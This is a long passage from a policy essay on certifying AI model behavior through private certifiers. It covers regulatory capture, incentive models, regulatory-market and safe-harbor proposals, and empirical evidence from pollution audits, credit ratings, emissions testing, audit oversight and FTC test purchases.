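Ayres and Braithwaite also described a pyramid of regulatory strategies for a whole industry. The state starts with self-regulation, moves to enforced self-regulation if that fails, and then writes direct rules, first with discretionary punishment and finally with automatic punishment. The threat of direct rules pushes firms to regulate themselves honestly. This threat may be hard to believe in AI, where legislatures often delegate because they lack the expertise to write the rules themselves.

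In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept dealing with the same firms, and when many inspectors came from the industry. Those conditions help build trust, but they also make capture and corruption easier. Frontier AI closely matches them because it has few developers and a small pool of specialists. Rotating inspectors makes corruption harder, but it also breaks up the relationships on which cooperation depends.

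To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party, an arrangement they called tripartism. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. If the regulator let a violation pass, the group could act on its own or expose the regulator. Most Australian states had recently moved in this direction on workplace safety, giving elected union representatives the right to accompany inspectors and receive their reports.

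The firm could capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the seat. They allowed the group to be self-interested, and suggested that car rental companies might make good watchdogs over car quality. For AI, a suicide-prevention charity might hold the seat for a clause on self-harm, and hospitals that buy AI models might hold the seat for one on medical advice. But a charity would need money to hire people who understand the test results, and developers would probably object that sharing the tests could leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards. German law already has a much weaker version of the idea, which requires recognized bodies to let youth welfare organizations ask for a review.

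### How a certifier comes to serve its clients

The economist George Stigler made the classic case against trusting regulators in 1971, when he wrote that industries "as a rule" acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture," though readers have associated the article with that idea ever since.

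The mechanism, which ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson, is that a few producers with a lot at stake can easily combine to lobby, fund campaigns and offer jobs to former officials, while millions of consumers with a little at stake each rarely do. Another article in ProMarket faults Stigler for overclaiming with the words "as a rule," which seems fair. Stigler was also writing about government regulation, so his argument counts against direct rules as much as against delegation. A private certifier faces the same lobbying and, because it is a business, some further pressures.

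Fees are the most obvious way a private certifier can be captured by the companies it certifies. American credit rating agencies originally charged investors for information about bonds. In the 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds, around the time financial rules started relying heavily on their ratings. Clark and Hadfield (2019), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, cite the law professor Frank Partnoy, who described what the issuers were buying as a regulatory license.

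Fees do less damage if clients have to accept the certifier they get. If they can choose, they can shop for an easy one. After errors had hurt the reputation of the rating agency Standard & Poor's, it recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors, according to research that Clark and Hadfield cite. (Economists have tested the effect of taking this choice away, in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.)

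Staff can also tie a certifier to its clients. A certifier's testers may have worked for an AI developer, may still own its shares and may hope to go back. In aviation the ties grew even closer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to appoint the engineers who checked aircraft on its behalf. They reported to the FAA, although the manufacturer paid them. Under a later program, the manufacturer's own safety organization selected the engineers and the company managed them.

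A certifier that depends on its client for information can approve a bad product in good faith. A drug executive told Braithwaite that the company instructed its staff to answer government inspectors' questions but volunteer nothing. AI developers control access to their internal tests and records of real conversations, so a certifier may not know what to ask for.

The industry may get the result it wants by shaping the standard before any testing begins. A former president of the American drug manufacturers' association recalled commenting on 60 proposed regulations over three or four years. At least a third never appeared in final form, and every one "picked up a significant part of our suggestions." In AI, the developers wrote the leading candidates for a behavior standard, and OpenAI also wrote the rubrics for grading models against its own.

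The supervising authority can fail independently of the certifiers, even if it deals only with them. In 2012 government investigators confirmed complaints that FAA managers had overridden their own staff's efforts to hold Boeing to account. Sometimes the authority has more work than it can handle. One FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing certification work on the agency's behalf and reviewed the work of nine in a year. Sometimes the legislature limits the authority's powers, as Congress did in 2006 when it barred the US securities regulator from regulating the substance of credit ratings or the methods behind them.

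### An illustrative model

A small model with invented numbers shows how some of these pressures combine. Suppose a certifier knows that a chatbot ought to fail. If it passes the chatbot anyway, there is a chance *d* that the state catches the lenient verdict and takes away the certifier's license, which is worth *L*. If it fails the chatbot, there is a chance *s* that the client leaves, taking away business worth *V*. A certifier that cares only about money stays strict if

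d × L ≥ s × V

A certifier has a financial reason to be strict if it expects to lose at least as much by being lenient. Suppose its license is worth $40 million and it loses the license if the state catches a lenient verdict. Suppose also that an ordinary client is worth $5 million and has a 40% chance of leaving after a strict verdict. Strictness then costs the certifier $2 million on average, so the state must catch at least 5% of lenient verdicts.

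| Situation | V | s | Smallest d that keeps the certifier strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary client | $5 million | 0.4 | 5% |
| Dominant client | $24 million | 0.4 | 24% |
| Dominant client that can switch more easily | $24 million | 0.8 | 48% |
| Clients cannot choose their certifier | Any | 0 | 0% |

Some of these detection rates would take only a few tests per certificate. If a chatbot breaks a clause in one conversation in a hundred, an authority that tried 28 independent prompts on that clause would see a violation about 24% of the time. But to reach that rate overall, it would have to recheck every certificate. If it rechecked one in ten, *d* could never exceed 10%. It would also have to show that the certifier had been lenient, since an honest certifier could have missed such a rare failure too.

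The authority must also be willing to act. If it revokes the license in only a quarter of the cases it catches, it has to catch 20% of lenient verdicts for an ordinary client and 96% for the dominant one. The pyramid helps because a smaller penalty that the authority will use can deter as well as a larger one that it usually won't. A $10 million fine that it imposed in every case it caught would deter a certifier as well as a $40 million revocation that it imposed in a quarter of them.

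The model leaves out a lot. A reputation for leniency may attract new clients, which makes leniency more tempting than the formula implies. A certifier that has lost its dominant client also has less to lose, because the value of its license depends partly on its clients. Many examiners, however, would refuse out of professional pride to pass a dangerous product, whatever it cost their employer. The formula also covers only deliberate leniency, but a certifier can be wrong simply because it lacks information.

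The last row of the table looks better than it should for the same reason. If the state assigns certifiers to clients, a certifier no longer loses business by being strict, but it doesn't gain any by being careful either, so it might do sloppy work or impose pointless demands. Developers could also still lobby the authority that assigns the certifiers.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, the later version of their proposal, Hadfield and Clark (2026) want governments to require AI companies to buy regulation from licensed private firms. Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would presumably be one of the buyers. They argue that legislatures can't turn broad aims into technical tests fast enough, and that industry standards bodies have no democratic mandate to decide questions such as what counts as fair. Under their proposal,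 governments would set the outcomes and private regulators would find ways to achieve them.

For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving, while another might use a different method. Each car company would have to choose a regulator but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on leniency, because each would have to show that it met the government's targets to keep its license.

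Hadfield and Clark also apply the design to the risk that AI models help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed company to attack their models to find weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose testing justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists, and would raise the standard as attacks improved. This example is less convincing as regulation by outcomes, because a government can count car accidents but can't wait for biological attacks to find out which private regulator was lax. It has to rely on the experts' judgment of the tests.

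Behavior standards fall somewhere in between. A government could set targets for answers to test questions. A Chinese technical standard already requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. Such targets would make leniency easier to detect, although good answers to test questions don't prove that fewer users come to harm.

In the model, making it easy to switch regulators raises *s*, so the state has to catch more of the lenient verdicts. Hadfield and Clark warned in the earlier paper that without strong oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards. Their main safeguard is a government that measures results and can restrict, suspend or revoke a license, which amounts to a short pyramid. They add that rivals have a reason to expose a regulator that cheats, and that watching five or ten regulators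 is easier than watching 1,000 companies.

The last argument works for industries with 1,000 companies. If there are five frontier developers and five private regulators, the government has just as many organizations to oversee, and every client provides a large share of its regulator's income. Hadfield and Clark accept that a competitive market would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular type of AI. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share, but that would do little to reduce a regulator's dependence on a client that provides most of its income.

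Since 2017, several countries have accepted a single private audit of each medical device maker, and officials go along on some audits to check the auditors. By August 2018 there were 14 auditors for 2,711 manufacturers, so most clients were probably small enough for an auditor to lose. Clark and Hadfield note that a firm that captured one government would still face the others, though they thought it was too early to judge the results.

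In England and Wales, a 2007 law put competing regulators of lawyers under an independent board. But few lawyers could switch regulators because they would have had to retrain, and Clark and Hadfield were disappointed by how little the regulators innovated. Still, a certifier can more easily be strict when its clients can't leave. Competition is supposed to produce better tests, but it also pressures certifiers to give clients favorable verdicts.

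### Protection from lawsuits in return for joining

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) draws heavily on regulatory markets but makes joining voluntary. Under this proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could ask one of them for a certificate, and that body would audit the developer once a year. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims (private lawsuits for damages) over harm that others cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. California's SB 813, a bill from the same year, followed a similar idea.

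Ball, a policy researcher, argues that developers should not be liable for everything people do with a general technology, just as a telephone company does not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. The proposal leaves developers liable for harm from their own use of their models and for violations of statutes such as civil rights laws. It fits some behavior standards poorly. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user has not obviously been "misused," so the safe harbor might give its developer little reason to seek a certificate for that kind of behavior.

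Because joining is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a strict verdict can change certifiers or leave the scheme. The option to leave should raise *s*, unless the developer values the protection very highly. Ball's main defense against a race to the bottom is collective punishment. If the commission revokes a lax body's license, every developer that body certified loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier known to be easy on others.

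The threat of revocation makes leniency less attractive to the clients themselves, but only if they believe the commission would carry it out. If one body certified most of the leading developers, revoking its license would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Clark and Hadfield describe a similar problem with credit ratings. So many financial rules relied on them that the threat to withdraw an agency's approval lost credibility. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. Ordinary leniency, such as passing a model that breaks a clause a little too often, would then carry hardly any penalty. And if developers could get a certificate from another body within weeks, even revocation would do them little harm.

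The safe harbor may also make leniency harder to detect. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents that could reveal that a certifier ignored a known problem. Ball replies, in effect, that the courts rarely get that far, since most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement. The exception for gross negligence would also still allow some lawsuits. A legislature could allow more by adopting one of Ball's weaker options, in which a certificate creates only a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim can try to disprove.

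Ball suggests that employees of the private bodies might have to sell their shares in AI companies, that people who recently worked in the industry could not sit on the boards, and that the law might cap the proportion of staff with an industry background. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the certifier would still need to keep its clients.

Both proposals let the developer choose its certifier. Changing this would be difficult under Ball's proposal because participation is voluntary, and a developer that might be assigned a strict certifier could opt out and accept the risk of being sued. Hadfield and Clark's scheme is compulsory, so the government could assign private regulators to developers. The regulators would then have to compete for licenses instead of clients, and the government would have to judge which of them had the better tests, a task that Hadfield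 and Clark had hoped to leave largely to the market.

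## Experiments on who chooses and pays the auditor

In a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists assigned auditors to some factories, mostly textile mills, that had previously chosen and paid the firms that measured their pollution. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. This is the strongest evidence that a checker's independence changes what it reports. Good studies of bond ratings, car inspections and company audits were not randomized, but each isolates the effect of something that the Gujarat trial changed only along with other things.

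### How plants bought their audits

A 1996 court order required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sampled waste water and chimney gases. The firm then sent its report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The system had serious safeguards on paper (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Auditors needed relevant degrees and recertification by the regulator every two years. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

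Audit prices suggest that these rules achieved little. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and plants that disclosed their payments reported an average of about $480. Doing the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors were presumably inventing some of their readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them. Industry went to court and failed to get the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

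### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
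- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. Auditors' reports could then be compared with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

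| Share of readings within the legal limit | According to auditors | According to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditors | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants with assigned auditors | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The old system did worst on particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the colleges' back-checks found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range, which suggests that plants weren't aiming for it to save money. A reading just under the limit probably attracted less attention than a very low one. The new system reduced this bunching but didn't end it. 39% of the assigned auditors' readings were still in that range, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

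Better auditors did not cause the improvement. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it had been assigned to than at a plant that had chosen it. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a financial incentive. This is a problem for schemes that rely mainly on a recognition procedure to keep certifiers honest, because a state can check a certifier's qualifications carefully and still get false reports if the certifier's income depends on them.

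The trial can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money without reporting more accurately, and back-checks are less effective if plants can still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. When it began, the pollution that assigned auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary), against the trend of the previous year. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise.

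### Cleaner plants, up to a point

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found it was about a fifth of a standard deviation lower at those with assigned auditors. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

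The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pollution fell without a large rise in compliance because the dirtiest plants made the cuts, and many of them started far above the limit. These plants were also the most likely to be punished, so honest audits gave them the most reason to cut pollution. When the regulator found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

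Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, and that the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors over more than two years. The trial also didn't test how to fund the audits, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool and the plants got their audits free. A permanent scheme would need a levy, and the industry would have good reason to fight over its size.

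### More inspections by the state

The state could also keep the private audit system as it is and send more of its own inspectors. The same economists tested this in Gujarat during the audit trial. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

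The extra visits probably achieved little because they went to the wrong plants. When inspectors used their own judgment, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest could get ten. The extra visits were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a simulation built on the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that doubling inspections achieved little. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, though it used that information well. More accurate audits could have supplied some of what it was missing.

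### When bond issuers started paying

The effect of who pays is easier to isolate in credit ratings, because Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1970, while Standard & Poor's waited until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched.

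While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. A general improvement in the bond market can't easily explain the increase, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too. The increase appeared only where Standard & Poor's had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

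The higher ratings may also have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that a company shares more private information with a rating agency when the two have a contract. After the switch, agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits. But a company that pays a large fee may have both more influence over the agency and more information to share with it, so the pattern across bonds doesn't show how much each contributed to the higher ratings. Certifiers of AI models could likewise get both more pressure and more information from the developers that pay them.

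Having someone other than the audited company pay the auditor may only replace one conflict of interest with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes preliminary evidence that raters can favor the interests of an investor who pays them, although the bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Businesses that use an AI model could have a similar conflict if they paid for its audit. A hospital that has built its appointment system around a model, for example, would want it to pass, as the developer would. The Gujarat pool avoided this problem because nobody with an interest in a particular audit paid for it.

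### Car owners who can go next door

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price of a test, so garages can compete by passing cars but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages from 2007 to 2010 and compared garages that had many rivals within 0.2 miles with those that had few.

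Each extra rival raised the pass rate by a little under a tenth of a percentage point. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, roughly one in a hundred cars that should have failed got through because of one more competitor. This average effect is small, but the first rival's effect was about three times as large. The effect of competition also adds to any cheating that happens without it. Earlier studies of an older testing method, which Bennett and colleagues cite, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

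Bennett and colleagues compared cars of the same make and model and allowed for age, mileage and neighborhood, because areas with more garages might have better cars. Garages that tested only their own organization's fleet, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby, which suggests that leniency did not come from garages teaching each other tricks. Competition also did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

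The remaining possibility was that garages with more rivals worked harder to repair cars honestly. A difference in the rules for older and newer cars helps test this. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before a test, but this also resets the car's internal checks, and a car with too many incomplete checks fails. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars, so cheating was easier with the older cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. The comparison is imperfect because older cars fail more often anyway, which gives a lenient garage more opportunities to cheat. Together with the evidence from fleets and luxury cars, though, it makes a convincing case that competition made garages more lenient.

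Repeat business was the garages' main reward for leniency. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year, and servicing a car could bring in far more than the test fee of $11 or $27. An AI certifier that also sold consulting to developers would have a similar reason to be lenient. Competition affected new garages more, raising their pass rates about four times as much per rival as those of established garages. This matters for AI certification because if a government opens a market for it, all the certifiers will be new.

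State supervision did not remove the problem. In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. A stricter standard may not help either if inspectors can adjust the results. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

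### Auditors whom someone can inspect

After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the financial auditors of companies listed in the United States and punish bad work, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. The board is a private nonprofit corporation with legal powers, so it resembles the supervising authority in a co-regulatory scheme.

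The board must also inspect foreign auditors whose clients are listed in the United States, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not, and found that those open to inspection did better audits. This suggests that supervision can help even when nobody changes who chooses and pays the auditor.

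This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Governments decided which auditors the board could inspect, and a country that keeps foreign inspectors out may differ in other ways that affect its audits, such as how easily investors can sue. Researchers also can't check an audit by taking a second sample, as they can with waste water, so they have to judge audit quality from indirect signs, such as how often auditors warn that a client may go out of business.

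*Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examined the same auditors' work for clients not listed in the United States. Across 55 countries, audits of these clients improved after the board first inspected the auditor, beyond any effect of knowing that an inspection might come. An auditor that improves its methods for one client may find it easier to use them for all. In Gujarat, by contrast, firms kept filing false reports for the plants where they expected no checks. Some became more accurate at those plants too after the colleges unexpectedly back-checked one of their clients in this group. Auditors seem to respond to inspections they have experienced or think likely, and an authority's formal right to inspect seems to have little effect until the authority uses it.

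### What carries over to AI

None of these studies involved AI, and the differences are large. Two laboratories that sample the same pipe will both report pollution in milligrams per liter, and a large discrepancy between them needs explaining. Many clauses of a behavior standard have no such agreed measure. The Gujarat trial also had 473 plants and several dozen audit firms, far more than there are leading AI developers.

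Back-checks should still work for clauses that competent graders apply in the same way, such as OpenAI's rule against telling a suicidal user where to buy rope. A supervising authority could repeat some of the certifier's tests, add its own prompts and compare the verdicts. In some ways this would be easier than in Gujarat, because the authority would not have to send anyone up a chimney to take measurements, and it could test exactly the same product if the developer keeps a copy of the version that the certifier tested.

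On less clear clauses, the direction of the disagreements is more useful than their number. Suppose a certifier and a back-checker grade the same 400 answers and disagree about 40 of them. If both apply the same rubric honestly, each should be the more lenient grader in about half of the 40. Chance would make the certifier more lenient in 30 or more only about once in a thousand such comparisons. But a certifier that sincerely reads the clause more permissively would produce the same pattern, so the authority would have to settle what the clause means before accusing anyone.

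The accuracy bonus is harder to transfer. It worked in Gujarat because accuracy meant measuring a physical quantity closely. On a disputed clause, accuracy would mean predicting the back-checker's grade, and certifiers would learn to copy the back-checker's opinions. The bonus makes sense only for clauses on which independent graders already agree.

Random assignment can work even with few developers, though probably in a different form. If five developers were each assigned one of four certifiers, the results would depend heavily on chance, and nobody could tell a lenient certifier from one that had been assigned a well-behaved model. The authority could instead assign clauses of the standard at random. If the standard had 60 clauses, each certifier could test every developer's model on 15 of them, with a new draw each year. A developer would gain little by pleasing any one certifier, and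 the authority could check whether results on the same clauses changed when a different certifier took over.

If certifiers were assigned to developers, every certifier would need access to every developer, and developers would worry about trade secrets. Certifiers would also spend more time learning how each company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, but longer assignments give the two sides more time to grow close.

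A central pool addresses the danger that a certifier gets most of its income from one client, which is more serious in AI than it was in Gujarat. Developers would still pay into the pool, as they would under some proposals for a fund for AI evaluators, and five companies can lobby together more easily than 473 can. If they could withhold or renegotiate their contributions, they would regain as a group much of the power they had lost individually, so a levy fixed by law would be safer.

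The findings on competition probably apply more strongly to AI. New York's garages bent the rules for customers worth perhaps a couple of thousand dollars a year each, and an AI developer could be worth millions to a certifier. Two certifiers would be enough to create pressure to be lenient, since the first rival had the largest effect on garages. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that in recent American experience concern for reputation has not been enough without regulatory oversight.

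The 2018 trial is also relevant to how an authority spends its testing budget. An authority needs to test a random sample of prompts to check whether a certifier reports honestly, because the certifier can't predict the sample and the results are comparable. It also needs testers to follow complaints, past incidents and their own suspicions, because random sampling is a poor way to find the worst failures, which may appear only in long or unusual conversations.

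The sizes of the effects in Gujarat don't transfer to AI. Nobody knows how many false passes AI certifiers would give, or whether assigning the certifiers would remove 80% of them. It is even less clear how much developers would improve their models in response. Gujarat's regulator already cut off some plants' electricity, and the plants furthest over the limit reduced their pollution most. An accurate report that a chatbot mishandles suicidal users would put similar pressure on its developer only if the state was prepared to act on it.

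Independent certifiers may also get less cooperation from developers. A pollution auditor inside a plant can sample the waste water without the manager's help, but an AI certifier relies more on its client. If paying for ratings did encourage bond issuers to share more information, a certifier that the developer neither chose nor paid might learn less. A legislature that assigns certifiers would therefore need to give them a legal right to the developer's internal test results and usage records, with penalties for developers that withhold them.

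## Compliance measured by test purchases, label checks and content studies

Between 2000 and 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, repeatedly sent teenagers into stores and movie theaters to try to buy things the entertainment industry had rated unsuitable for them. Over that time the share who managed to buy a video game rated M, for ages 17 and up, fell from 85% to 13%. This counts against the view that self-regulation works only under state supervision, because the state had not recognized the rating scheme and could not overrule it. Studies that counted warning labels on games and privacy practices in children's apps found much worse compliance, and the FTC had formally approved the programs that certified some of those apps.

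### Teenagers at the checkout

The shoppers were 13- to 16-year-olds without a parent. For the 2003 survey, an FTC contractor sent them to 899 stores and theaters in 39 states. They tried to buy M-rated games, tickets to R-rated films (which children under 17 may see only with an adult), R-rated DVDs, and albums with a parental advisory label. Later surveys added "unrated" DVDs, for which studios recut R-rated films and did not submit the new version for a rating. The table combines the comparison of results up to 2006 in FTC (2007) with the results of the four later surveys.

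| Share of teenagers able to buy | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated game | 85% | 78% | 69% | 42% | 20% | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Ticket to an R-rated film | 46% | 48% | 36% | 39% | 35% | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| R-rated DVD | – | – | 81% | 71% | about half | 54% | 38% | 30% |
| Unrated DVD | – | – | – | 71% | about half | 58% | 47% | 30% |
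| Album with advisory label | 85% | 90% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 72% | 64% | 47% |

Game stores improved most, and the big chains did better than small sellers. In an FTC survey of games alone, run from October 2005 to January 2006, national chains sold to 35% of the teenagers, and local and regional stores sold to 63%. Cashiers asked for the shopper's age in half of the attempts, up from 15% in 2000.

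The same chain could be much stricter about selling games to teenagers than DVDs. FTC (2008) reported that Best Buy sold M-rated games to 20% of the teenagers who tried to buy them and unrated DVDs to 81%. In 2012, according to the FTC, Target turned away all 37 teenagers who tried to buy a game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51%. Target's true rate for games may have been above zero, since a chain that sold to 8% of teenagers would still refuse 37 in a row about one time in twenty. The FTC tested both products in the same chains, so its attention can't explain the difference.

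The private schemes behind the labels probably explain more of it. The ESRB, the games industry's rating board, could fine publishers that marketed M-rated games to teenagers. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) explains that most of the game retailers also belonged to an ESRB council that audited members with its own mystery shoppers. Nearly all the game retailers had systems that prompted cashiers to ask for photo ID. The music industry had declined to adopt any rules against marketing explicit albums to children.

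Music also shows the limits of publishing test results. The FTC published figures for record stores as well as game stores, and after twelve years record stores still sold to nearly half of the teenage test shoppers. But publicity may have helped at the start. FTC chairman Leibowitz recalled in *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz on the Commission's Sixth Follow-up Report* that the first report, in 2000, had surprised even executives at the companies it described.

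The threat of legislation is another possible cause. Sales of M-rated games to teenagers fell fastest between 2003 and 2008, when states such as California and Illinois were passing laws against selling or renting violent games to minors. The Supreme Court struck down California's law in June 2011, but sales to teenagers did not rise in the only later survey. That survey, about a year after the ruling, and the last one before it both found a rate of 13%. This suggests that fear of such laws was not all that kept cashiers strict, though a year is a short time, and a chain that already prompts its cashiers to check ID has little reason to stop. The threat may therefore have been needed to create the system but not to keep it going.

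These surveys show that a private scheme can change conduct a great deal without state recognition. They leave open whether recognition would have added anything, because none of the schemes they covered had it. The FTC supported self-regulation largely because of the First Amendment, so a recognized scheme was hardly an option. Conditions were also unusually favorable. A few national chains sold many of the games, cashiers only had to check an ID, and a teenager could test compliance by trying to buy a game.

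Checks by cashiers could not stop studios from using unrated DVDs to get around the rating scheme. A studio could have the theatrical version of a film rated R, add material that might have earned a stricter rating, and sell the new version on disc without resubmitting it. The FTC found that unrated versions outsold rated ones by as much as eight to one. It asked the film industry either to rate the discs again or to tell buyers in every advertisement that the content had changed. A developer creates the same problem when it updates a certified AI model, which may happen every few weeks.

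By 2009 the FTC had also noticed that children could avoid the cashier by buying games online with gift cards, and that most phone games carried no ESRB rating. Its 2012 survey, released in 2013, appears to have been its last. Downloads have since replaced most sales of boxed games, so the 13% figure describes a way of buying games that has largely disappeared.

### Warning labels for loot boxes

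Loot boxes are in-game purchases with random contents. A player pays, directly or with in-game currency, and may get a rare weapon or something nearly worthless. Because this resembles gambling, the ESRB and its European counterpart PEGI announced in April 2020 that they would add a label, "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)", to games that contain them. For downloads, the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) system generates ratings and labels automatically from a questionnaire the developer fills in.

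In *Beneath the label*, Xiao (2023) first checked whether PEGI and the ESRB agreed. Of the 66 games that at least one of them had labeled, both had labeled only 26, or 39%. The two bodies' replies explained most of the disagreements. Thirty of the games predated the label, which PEGI had invited publishers to add to older games and the ESRB had not. Another five games had no loot boxes, or none in Europe. Among the 31 games that both bodies had a fair chance to label, they agreed on 26, or 84%. Xiao blamed the ESRB for four of the five remaining errors and PEGI for one, and each body admitted to one. The agreement rate doesn't measure accuracy, since both bodies could have missed the same game.

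The automated system did much worse. Xiao checked 100 games on Google's app store that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes, and only 29 had the label. Xiao replayed the other 71, and all of them still sold loot boxes. The IARC answered that it had introduced the label on Google's store in February 2022 and did not require it for games rated earlier, but it admitted to three errors. Xiao then quickly found 11 newer releases without the label, though the IARC replied that many of their developers had applied for a rating before the label existed.

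A parent looking at a popular game with loot boxes had a 29% chance of seeing the warning, whatever the reason, but the IARC defended its record by measuring it against a duty it had defined itself, which left out most of the games children were playing. A scheme can come close to full compliance if it writes the rule narrowly enough. A certifier of AI models could likewise report that every model it examined had passed while most people used models or versions it never examined.

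The IARC agreed to label 79 of the 84 unlabeled games on a list Xiao sent it, and most had the label within days. But it labeled only some regional versions of two games, and one version that Xiao hadn't specifically pointed out still had no label a week later. The raters could evidently correct errors quickly but relied on an outsider to find them.

In *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels* (2023), Xiao found correct labels on 89% of the relevant games in Microsoft's store, 70% in Sony's, 54% in Nintendo's and 7% in the Epic Games Store. All four fell short of Xiao's 95% target. The results partly supported the raters' suggestion that stores with fewer games would do better.

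### Odds, laws and app stores
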